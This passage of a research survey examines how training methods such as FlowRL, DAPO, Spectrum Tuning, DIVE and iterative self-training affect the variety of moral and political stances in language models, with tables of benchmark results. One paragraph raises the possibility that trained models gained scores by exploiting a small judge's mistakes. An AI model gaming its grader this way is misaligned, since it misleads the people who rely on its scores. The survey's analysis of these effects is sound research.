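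The setting was also far from the one that in theory gives proportional representation. With β at 0.1, a global temperature of 2 means an entropy weight of 0.2. At that weight, the minority's answer in the earlier 80/20 example appears only about once in a thousand attempts. Any larger minority share in the political test must have another cause, such as training that stopped short of the optimum, a reference model that already favoured the minority view, or statements on which the learned rewards were nearly equal.

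The scores don't reflect the model's reasons, so a model could reject a statement 32 times for 32 different reasons and still have a spread of zero.

### Five training methods on moral dilemmas

In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested FlowRL on moral reasoning. FlowRL samples in proportion to an exponential of the reward. They expected it to outperform methods that only maximize reward, because moral dilemmas seem to have several good answers. They trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with FlowRL and four reward-maximizing methods: PPO, GRPO, REINFORCE++ and DAPO. REINFORCE++ standardizes advantages across the whole batch instead of within each group, and DAPO modifies GRPO by changing how training limits each update and selects samples.

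The dilemmas came from MoReBench, a benchmark in which people wrote a separate scoring guide, or rubric, for each case. Its Public part contains everyday conflicts of values. Its Theory part asks the model to reason within one of five frameworks: utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics, or justice as fairness. A rubric lists things a good answer should do, such as weighing the interests of everyone affected, and things it should avoid. Each item has a weight wᵢ, and a judge decides whether the answer meets it (jᵢ = 1) or not (jᵢ = 0). The reward is

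r(x,y) = Σ₊ wᵢjᵢ / Σ₊ wᵢ − Σ₋ |wᵢ|jᵢ / Σ₋ |wᵢ|

where Σ₊ adds over the desirable items and Σ₋ over the undesirable ones. An answer that meets every desirable item and no undesirable one earns 1, and the reverse earns −1.

MoReBench normally uses GPT-5 as the judge, but this would have been too slow and expensive for training, so Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on GPT-5's judgements. Its judgements matched GPT-5's 87.07% of the time on the Public part and 69.21% on the Theory part.

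The table shows the score for a single answer, followed by the average over eight answers.

| Method | Public, Qwen | Public, Llama | Theory, Qwen | Theory, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.44 / 0.45 | 0.45 / 0.43 | 0.49 / 0.51 |
| PPO | 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.55 / 0.50 | 0.52 / 0.54 |
| GRPO | 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.53 / 0.54 | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.60 / 0.57 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.64 / 0.64 |
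| DAPO | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.72 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.74 / 0.76 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 / 0.61 | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.72 / 0.70 |

DAPO, which maximizes reward, scored highest in every column, so a method does not need to match a reward distribution to score well. FlowRL, which does match one, beat PPO and GRPO in every column. It also beat REINFORCE++ on the Theory part, lost to it on Public with Qwen, and was about level with it on Public with Llama. In every column, DAPO's lead over GRPO, which also maximizes reward, is larger than its lead over FlowRL. The details of a training method therefore seem to matter at least as much as whether it maximizes reward or matches a distribution. The table has only one distribution-matching method and no margins of error, so it cannot show which of the two approaches scores better.

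The small judge appears to have produced these final scores as well as the training rewards. If so, some of the improvement may come from exploiting its mistakes. This is a greater concern on the Theory part, where the judge disagreed with GPT-5 about three times in ten.

### The case against diversity-seeking training

Zhang and colleagues cite the scores as evidence that moral reasoning does not need training methods that seek diversity. To look for an explanation, they took 500 high-scoring answers to each question from MoReBench-Public and from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. They converted the answers to embeddings and plotted them with t-SNE, a method for drawing many-dimensional data as a flat map. In all six examples they show, the mathematical answers form several separate groups, which they interpret as different solution strategies, while the moral answers gather in one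 main region.

On this account, the good answers to a moral question are similar, so a method that maximizes reward finds them efficiently. FlowRL also assigns some probability to lower-scoring answers and gains little from doing so.

They support this with the case of a fashion blogger who receives an unreleased dress from a brand. A positive review would bring career opportunities, but the dress is poorly made. The paper outlines two answers from each of the models trained with FlowRL, DAPO and REINFORCE++. All six answers describe the situation, list the pros and cons of praising the dress and of exposing its faults, and recommend much the same compromise of publishing an honest but constructive review and contacting the brand privately. The answers differ in small ways, such as whether the blogger should ask about a replacement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the answers mention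 many interests but lack the pluralism one might expect from different ethical frameworks.

### Average scores and variety

The scores in the table do not measure diversity, because the expected average of eight answers is the same as the expected score of one. The second number in each cell is only a steadier estimate of the first. Zhang and colleagues take FlowRL's lack of improvement over eight answers as a sign that its diversity brought no benefit. Suppose one model always scores 0.6, while another scores 0.4 half the time and 0.8 the other half. Both have an expected average of 0.6 over any number of answers, but the best of eight would score 0.6 for the first model and, more than 99% of the time, 0.8 for the second. The best score would therefore have been a fairer test of whether variety helps a search, though it would not show whether the verdicts differed.

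FlowRL's basic objective includes an entropy bonus, so its ideal policy also cannot have a higher average reward than one that maximizes reward alone. FlowRL's second place could mean that it preserved some variety and scored slightly lower as a result, or that it preserved none and trained less effectively than DAPO. Telling which happened would require classifying and counting the verdicts in repeated answers to each dilemma, but Zhang and colleagues do not report those counts.

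### What the rubric rewards

The rubrics are supposed to allow several defensible resolutions of a dilemma, but they add up points for the considerations an answer mentions, which can favour one comprehensive template. Suppose the rubric for the man with the dating-site problem gives 3 points for considering his sister's right to know, 2 for asking whether the profile is old, 2 for considering the effect on his relationship with her, and 1 for a practical next step. An answer that includes all four would then get the highest score.

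A short reply that tells him to inform her because she has a right to know scores 4 of the 8 points, or 0.5. A short reply that tells him to ask the husband whether the profile is old scores 0.375. A long reply that covers all four items scores 1.0, whether it advises him to tell her or to approach the husband. The rubric gives neither verdict an advantage, but replies score much higher if they go through the same considerations.

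Distribution matching would not remove this preference. With β at 15, the value in the FlowRL paper, a reward gap of 0.5 makes the comprehensive reply about 1,800 times as likely as a short one that was equally likely under the reference model. The two comprehensive replies with opposite verdicts would keep the same relative probability as under the reference model. A model could therefore match FlowRL's target exactly and still produce one template, with a single dominant verdict if the reference model already favored that verdict.

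The blogger case fits this explanation, since a rubric of this kind would encourage the answers' common outline of analysis, pros and cons, and decision. The dilemma also has an obvious compromise that lets the blogger be honest and stay on good terms with the brand. A question with no middle option might have divided the answers more. In this example, FlowRL's verdicts were no more varied than DAPO's, but the paper includes no answers from before training, so the example does not show whether training narrowed the advice or whether the models would have given it anyway.

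### What the clusters measure

The t-SNE maps depend on the same rewards, since Zhang and colleagues plotted only high-scoring answers. If the rubric gives higher scores to long, balanced replies, this selection will remove most other replies before plotting. A different rubric, such as one that rewarded a well-argued case from a single principle, might produce several clusters from the same dilemma.

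The embedding may hide further differences. Two replies that list the same pros and cons but choose opposite options share most of their text, and embeddings are often poor at separating opposite sides of a question. The embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, also cuts off texts after 256 word pieces by default. The printed answers state their decision last, so if the researchers kept this default, the decisions in longer answers did not affect the map.

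A t-SNE map is also a weak basis for comparing how varied answers are. The method is designed to keep close neighbours together, but it does not preserve the distances between groups, and its output depends on the settings. Zhang and colleagues give no numerical measure of spread with the maps. The maps make it plausible that moral answers that score highly under this rubric resemble one another, but they are much weaker evidence that good moral answers in general do.

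Zhang and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They write that researchers have not agreed on a definition of diversity and that the result depends on how the reward is defined and implemented. They also note that suitable moral benchmarks and distribution-matching methods are scarce, and call for more experiments to test whether their conclusions generalize. Their result supports the claim that a model can score well on these rubrics without a training method that seeks diversity, which is narrower than the claim in the paper's title.

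### Training on the spread of human answers

Both SPL and FlowRL start from a reward, which has to represent people's views. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) instead trained models directly on varied answers. They assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including opinion surveys, individual ratings of chatbot answers, poems and draws from random distributions. Each training example describes the task, then lists several answers in random order. For a survey, these can be one person's answers to a series of questions.

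The loss is ordinary cross-entropy, counted only on the answers. Suppose 70% of the people in a group answer yes to a question and 30% answer no. If the model gives "yes" a probability of p, its average loss is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

The cross-entropy loss is lowest at p = 0.7, so the model does best by giving each answer as often as people do. If these answers were annotators' preferences, DPO would instead exaggerate the majority. Cross-entropy preserves variety here because the training data contains varied answers. It does not do so by itself, as seen in Olmo 3's Think model, which learned from two teachers.

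Sorensen and colleagues applied the method to the base versions of three open models and tested how well the models matched human answers in datasets from sources they had not used for training. Two of these datasets relate to moral and political stance. GlobalOQA contains answers to surveys about values from different countries, and Habermas contains the opinions of UK residents who took part in deliberations run with AI. Each prompt described the setting and asked a question, and the researchers compared the probability the model gave each answer option with the share of people who chose it.

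They measured the mismatch with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. It is zero when the distributions are identical and increases as they become more different.

| Dataset and model | Base model | Standard instruction-tuned model | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOQA, Gemma-3-12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| GlobalOQA, Qwen3-14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
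| GlobalOQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
| Habermas, Gemma-3-12B | 0.147 | 0.436 | 0.149 |
| Habermas, Qwen3-14B | 0.127 | 0.434 | 0.123 |
| Habermas, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.155 | 0.242 | 0.151 |

Spectrum Tuning matched people's answers much better than standard instruction tuning did, but it improved little on the base models. In 21 comparisons across seven datasets and three models, it was better than the base model in 10, statistically level in 10 and worse in one. The scoring somewhat favors the base models because the researchers rescaled the probabilities of the valid options to add up to one. Base models put only about half their probability on valid options, compared with over 90% after Spectrum Tuning.

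Sorensen and colleagues also started training from the instruction-tuned models. Averaged over models and datasets, the divergence fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as when they started from the base models. Standard post-training had therefore not destroyed the models' ability to represent divided opinion. Replacing the varied data with tasks that test knowledge and ability gave a divergence of 0.111, worse than the base models' 0.083, which again suggests that the gain came from the varied data.

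This is the strongest evidence here that training can bring a model's stances closer to those of a stated population. However, it concerns the probabilities the model assigns to fixed survey answers, and a model that predicts how a country's residents would answer may still give every user the same advice. The researchers did not test whether the match holds in ordinary conversation.

The new models are also poor assistants. On AlpacaEval 2, which tests general chat, the Spectrum-tuned Gemma scored 5.9, compared with 53.8 for the instruction-tuned version, and the Spectrum-tuned Qwen scored 30.4, compared with 63.1. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the best single answer and covering a distribution of answers may conflict so much that each needs a separate model. They also warn that their models follow any description, whatever its content, and would need further safety training.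 None of the models has more than 14 billion parameters.

Two other tests measured how well the models predicted individual people's survey answers and written opinions. Given some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey, Spectrum-tuned Gemma predicted the next answer correctly 42.6% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the base model and 40.4% for the instruction-tuned one. On written opinions from the Habermas data, the tuned model assigned people's texts about the same probability as the base model did. Those texts could include reasons, but each text received a single probability, so the test can't show how well the model predicted the reasons apart from the verdict or the wording.

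### Several roles in one chain of reasoning

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, added a diversity reward to training that included ethical questions. Their method, MultiRole-R1, first has a model invent roles with conflicting opinions, such as followers of different moral philosophies or people of different nationalities. The model reasons from each role's perspective, and the researchers join three of these passages into one long chain for supervised fine-tuning. They then train the model further with GRPO on the reward

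R = δ·R_acc + (1 − δ)·R_div

where R_acc is accuracy, R_div is diversity and δ sets the balance between them. The diversity score averages eight measures of wording and structure, including vocabulary, sentence length and the use of function words. None of them identifies an opinion.

The questions were multiple-choice, so Wang and colleagues counted how many different options appeared in each output. The three datasets were GlobalOpinionQA, a survey collection also called GlobalOQA; ETHICS, a set of moral judgements; and BBQ, a set of ambiguous questions designed to reveal social bias.

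| Training | GlobalOpinionQA | ETHICS | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with longer reasoning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on several roles | 1.91 | 1.38 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO for accuracy | 1.73 | 1.32 | 1.39 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO for accuracy and diversity | 2.07 | 1.41 | 1.44 |

Most of the increase came from fine-tuning on several roles. GRPO for accuracy alone removed some of it, and the diversity reward recovered what was lost and added a little more. On ETHICS, the final model scored only 0.03 above the fine-tuned one. The starting value of exactly 1 is hard to reconcile with a pilot test in which untrained models gave more opinions as the researchers added roles, so comparisons between the trained versions are safer.

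The small gain on ETHICS is unsurprising, because each question there has the same correct answer for every role. The method combines the roles' answers by majority vote and rewards the result if it matches the recorded judgement. Different stances within a chain can therefore help only by leading to that judgement. On GlobalOpinionQA, the correct answer depends on the role, so the reward allows the roles to disagree.

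These counts describe coverage within one output, but Wang and colleagues also measured how often at least one of five attempts at a GlobalOpinionQA question was correct, which depends on differences between outputs. This share fell during training when GRPO rewarded only accuracy and rose steadily when the reward included diversity. This suggests that rewarding varied wording can make a model try more of the available answers. It does not show how often the model gives each answer or whether its reasons change.

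Wang and colleagues first tried an entropy term, but the model degraded after about 70 training steps. They then added diversity to the reward, which was more stable in their experiments.

### Varied moral grounds

None of these experiments measures whether a model gives different moral reasons when it answers the same question again. The closest measure comes from *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, which trains a model to list several perspectives in one answer. Each entry names and explains a perspective, so two entries can support the same action for different reasons.

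The reference perspectives come from ValuePrism, a collection of 218,000 values, rights and duties that a model generated for about 31,000 human-written situations. People then reviewed the model's output. Spectrum Tuning's training data included about 1,100 sequences from ValuePrism, but Sorensen and colleagues did not test their models on the collection.

Counting grounds was difficult even with a reference list. When the researchers first converted ValuePrism into lists of perspectives, only 48.0% of the samples had no redundant entries. They raised this to 90.8% by filtering and rewriting. Many entries also shared moral or legal phrases, or repeated words from the question, so an embedding model scored different arguments as similar. The researchers therefore masked common words from the prompt and matched each generated perspective with at most one reference perspective.

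The reward combines three parts:

- coverage, the share of reference perspectives that the answer matches;
- uniqueness, the number of distinct perspectives divided by the number listed;
- a smaller reward for correct format.

Uniqueness prevents the model from earning the full reward by listing paraphrases. If an answer lists six perspectives but two are near-duplicates of each other, its uniqueness is 5/6.

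On new situations, a separate model judged how fully the answers covered the reference perspectives. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 16.6 with an ordinary prompt, 27.2 when the prompt asked for several perspectives, and 46.7 after training, without that request. This is substantial evidence that training can widen the range of moral considerations within an answer, although the reference list began as machine-generated text and may omit reasons that people would give.

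The reward scores each answer separately, so a model could get the maximum coverage score by giving the same complete list each time.

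## What survives repeated training on a model's own answers

Most of the experiments described so far trained a model once. Developers can also train in rounds. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model or the model itself scores them, and the selected answers become training data. The trained model then writes the answers for the next round, so losses of variety can accumulate.

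Suppose 80% of people think the man should tell his sister about the dating profile and 20% think he should say nothing. The minority's advice survives a round only if the model produces it, its score reaches the quality threshold, and the selection rule chooses it.

### Entering the pool

A position with probability p has a 1 − (1 − p)^N chance of appearing at least once in a pool of N answers, by the same formula used earlier for solving a problem in repeated attempts.

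| Share of the model's answers | Chance in a pool of 16 | Chance in a pool of 100 | Pool needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | 99.4% | 14 |
| 1% | 15% | 63% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 9.5% | 693 |
| 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.01% | about 693,000 |

The last two rows are roughly the minority shares that remained in the earlier 80/20 calculation with an entropy weight of 0.2 and with ordinary DPO. Selection can only keep answers that are already in the pool, so even a perfect diversity criterion cannot restore a missing position.

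A minority position is more likely to appear somewhere in a whole training set than in the pool of answers to one dilemma. If the model gives a minority position 0.1% of the time on each of 10,000 dilemmas, about 950 of the pools of 100 answers would contain a minority answer. Training on those answers might also make minority positions more common on the other dilemmas, if the model generalizes that way.

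The same problem affects preference data collected from people. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday prompts. The researchers had selected some of the answers to express opposing values, such as traditional versus secular values, or "survival" values (economic and physical security) versus self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the English answers of 21 language models matched only 41% of the participants' preference scores.

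When the researchers sampled four answers from a model at temperature 1, the set included a traditional answer 15% of the time on average, and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Raising the temperature did not consistently help. A grieving person who would prefer religious comfort cannot express that preference if all four answers are secular.

Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which one answer of a given kind makes another of that kind less likely. They implement it with a single prompt that asks for four responses representing diverse values, so the model writes each response with the earlier ones in its context. This raised coverage to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values. At the original rate, a developer would need at least 23 independent samples to reach 60% for traditional values.

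Zhang, Milli and colleagues then tested whether models could learn from such data. They took prompts from PRISM and had a GPT-4o judge mark whichever answer better expressed a given value. When the candidate answers were sampled independently, fine-tuned models beat their starting points only about half the time, even with candidates from 21 models. With negatively correlated candidates from a single model, they won about 70–90% of comparisons. The same judge labelled the data and decided the winners. The experiment shows that varied candidates let a model learn a neglected value, but it doesn't show that one model can retain several, because each model was trained towards only one.

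The researchers also used this sampling method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and annotators explained their choices in 44% of comparisons. The dataset could help researchers study how people disagree and the reasons they give. The sampling prompt only widens the pool of answers and doesn't indicate how common each position should be.

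### Passing the quality threshold

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an 80/20 preference corresponds to a reward gap of ln 4, or about 1.39. Suppose the rewards in a pool of answers span 4 points and the majority's answer scores highest. The table shows the result of applying DivPO's threshold, ρ, which is a fraction of that span.

| Threshold ρ | Largest gap admitted | Smallest minority whose answer passes |
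|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 40% |
| 30% | 1.2 | 23% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 12% |

A threshold of 30% therefore excludes the advice to say nothing, while 50% includes it. Like the entropy weight, the threshold cannot distinguish real disagreement from annotators' mistakes.

The threshold can also become stricter during training. If earlier rounds eliminate the worst answers and the span of scores shrinks to 2 points, a 50% threshold admits only answers within 1 point of the top, which excludes the minority's answer. If only the two positions remain, the minority's answer has the lowest score in the pool, so DivPO would use it as the rejected example. A fixed cut-off 2 points below the top would keep admitting it, provided the reward scale stayed the same.

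When a model scores its own answers, the scoring changes as the model does. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model to argue about moral dilemmas taken from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments at a time, compared them in pairs, and received higher rewards for the ones it preferred. They also tested its judgement on 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people. Reversing the order of a pair changed the model's preference in 29.9% of cases before training and 38.5% afterwards. On pairs where order changed neither the original model's preference nor the trained model's, each agreed with human ratings about 82% of the time. If this inconsistency grew over further rounds of training, chance would increasingly determine whether a minority answer passed.

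### Selection round after round

Once the minority's answer passes the threshold, a rarity criterion based on positions will choose it whenever it is the less common of the two. As with DIVLM's balanced categories, this pushes the model towards an equal split, regardless of how people are divided. If people are split 80/20, a model that splits its answers 50/50 has a total variation distance of 0.3 from the population, while a model that always gives the majority's answer has a distance of only 0.2.

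Selection by popularity instead makes the minority's position rarer. Suppose a model starts with exactly the right 80/20 split. In each round it writes two answers, one person drawn from the population picks the better one, and the model learns to reproduce the mix of winning answers. The minority's position wins whenever both answers support it, and a fifth of the time when they differ. If its current share is b, its next share is

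b² + 0.2 · 2b(1 − b)

Over six rounds, the share falls from 20% to 10.4%, 4.8%, 2.1%, 0.9%, 0.3% and 0.1%, although no one's views have changed. The share keeps falling because each round applies the same vote to answers that earlier votes have already filtered.

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, analyse a more general version of this process, in which the model's owner and the public each select answers. If both rank the same answers highest, only those answers survive in the long run, in the same proportions to one another as at the start. If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared ones survive. If they don't overlap at all, only favourites of the owner survive, and which ones depends on the public's preferences.

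They also prove that, when the two sides' favourites differ, this kind of selection cannot do all of the following:

- keep content that only one side favours, for both sides;
- give both sides equal influence;
- reach a result that does not depend on the starting distribution.

These results assume fixed preferences, perfect training and data that eventually consist almost entirely of the model's own selected answers. They do not cover criteria that reward rarity, which can favour an answer with a lower reward. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets users' preferences change as the model does. Training can then have a stable endpoint in which any single answer has all the probability, so whether a position survives can depend on where the process starts.

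Actual training may change a model's positions more slowly. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked stances on topics such as immigration and abortion through a single sequence of post-training. Ordinary preference datasets changed these stances little, because the chosen and rejected answers usually took similar positions. When the researchers built pairs with opposing stances, DPO strongly amplified a stance the model already favoured but moved the model only partway towards one it rarely took. Training a model to prefer a rare position may therefore take several rounds to have its full effect.

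### Six rounds with DIVE

In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) tested a diversity method for self-training on mathematics problems. They first fine-tuned Mistral-7B on worked solutions from GSM8K or MATH, then ran up to six rounds of the following procedure.

1. Sample 10 or 50 solutions to each training problem.
2. Sort them into correct and incorrect by checking the final answer.
3. Add them to the solutions from all earlier rounds.
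4. Remove outliers with Isolation Forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random and flags points that quickly end up alone. Here the points are embeddings of the solutions.
5. Pick one remaining solution at random, then keep adding whichever one most increases the diversity of the selected set.
6. Build up to five pairs of correct and incorrect solutions per problem, and train with DPO plus a term that imitates the correct ones.

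The comparison below uses 50 samples per problem and the most accurate round for each method. The diversity scores cover correct solutions only.

| Dataset and method | Distinct word sequences | Embedding distance | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, ordinary self-training | 0.309 | 0.106 | 71.8% | 97.5% |
| GSM8K, DIVE | 0.448 | 0.152 | 72.2% | 97.2% |
| MATH, ordinary self-training | 0.612 | 0.228 | 18.6% | 60.6% |
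| MATH, DIVE | 0.692 | 0.273 | 19.4% | 58.6% |

Diversity fell from round to round under ordinary self-training, while DIVE maintained or increased it. DIVE selected solutions using the two measures shown here, but it also increased the number of different equation sequences, which it had not used for selection. In this comparison, the added variety did not help the model solve more problems within 50 attempts. With 10 samples per problem, however, DIVE raised the share of MATH problems solved within 50 attempts from 58.0% to 61.0%.

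Qin and colleagues compared growing a pool from 10 to 60 solutions per problem either by keeping old solutions or by sampling more from the latest model. Keeping old solutions gave more diversity and needed only 60 samples per problem in total, compared with 210. They conclude that sampling more later does not easily recover variety lost early. This is the most relevant result for minority positions, because a position that makes up 5% of a model's answers has a 92% chance of appearing among the first 50, and it would then stay in the pool even if the model stopped producing it.

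Outlier removal could cancel this advantage. Qin and colleagues did not test moral questions, so this is an inference from how the method works. In mathematics, the final answer provides a separate check on correctness. On a moral question, the filter might remove a lone religious argument among dozens of secular ones as an outlier, only because its vocabulary and concerns differ, before the diversity step could select it. A minority verdict in familiar language would be more likely to pass the filter, but the diversity step might not choose it because its embedding could be close to the majority's. A developer could reduce both risks by identifying positions first and then removing poor answers within each one.

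Variety also fell faster on easy problems. Diversity among correct solutions dropped by 43.8% on problems the model usually got right, compared with 19.7% on the hardest. Karouzos and colleagues found something similar in Olmo 3, where easier tasks with one dominant strategy lost the most variety. If the same holds for moral questions, alternatives would disappear fastest where the model already strongly favours one verdict.

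Comparing new material with earlier rounds also helped *R-Diverse* (2026), a system that writes its own mathematics questions. It penalizes questions that repeat earlier ones or test the same skill in different words. With Qwen3-4B, its average mathematics score rose over five rounds to 52.6, while the score of R-Zero, a similar system, fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9. A version for moral questions would need to recognize the same argument in new wording.

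### Stance over several rounds

DIVE and *R-Diverse* do not measure stance. Two other experiments follow political positions or beliefs over several rounds, but neither uses a diversity objective.

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, trained small models on tweets by US senators for 20 generations. In each generation, they trained a fresh base model on a mixture of human and generated tweets. Another model rated the political lean of the generated tweets. The shares of extreme left-wing and right-wing tweets fell and the share of neutral ones rose, while moderate tweets on both sides kept about the same share. No reward model selected the tweets, so positions can become rarer in such a loop even when nobody scores them lower.

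Fresh human data can limit such losses. On another collection of tweets, the variety of content hardly changed when one in sixteen newly added posts was synthetic. The loss grew with the synthetic share until about half of the new posts were synthetic, then levelled off.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models traits such as superstitious optimism or a cynical view of human nature, then trained each new version on the previous version's output. With supervised fine-tuning, the traits usually persisted or faded. Amplification was rare and fragile, and in one case two extra examples in the initial training set of 24 made the trait fade instead.

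DPO strengthened a trait when each round continued training the previous round's model, with that model's answers as the chosen examples and the original model's as the rejected ones. Restarting from the original model each round mostly prevented this. As the trait strengthened, the spread of the model's probability over possible text initially rose too, so a developer who tracked only that measure could have concluded that the model was becoming more diverse while its answers increasingly expressed the same outlook.

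The method in *Consistency Is Not Validity* suggests one way to keep moral positions from competing with each other. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues assigned each group of eight arguments to one of five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism or Kantian ethics. Kantian arguments competed only with other Kantian arguments, so selection could not eliminate a framework for being less popular. Over two passes through the dilemmas, the style of argument still changed in much the same way under all five frameworks, with more use of "must" and "should".

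The trained model's verdicts also became more stable. On ambiguous dilemmas from another benchmark, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. Some variation in a model's verdicts therefore only reflects how the question is laid out, and losing it does not reduce moral diversity. But accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, so the greater stability did not come with better moral judgement. The researchers did not measure how often the model gave each verdict when asked the same question repeatedly without an assigned framework.
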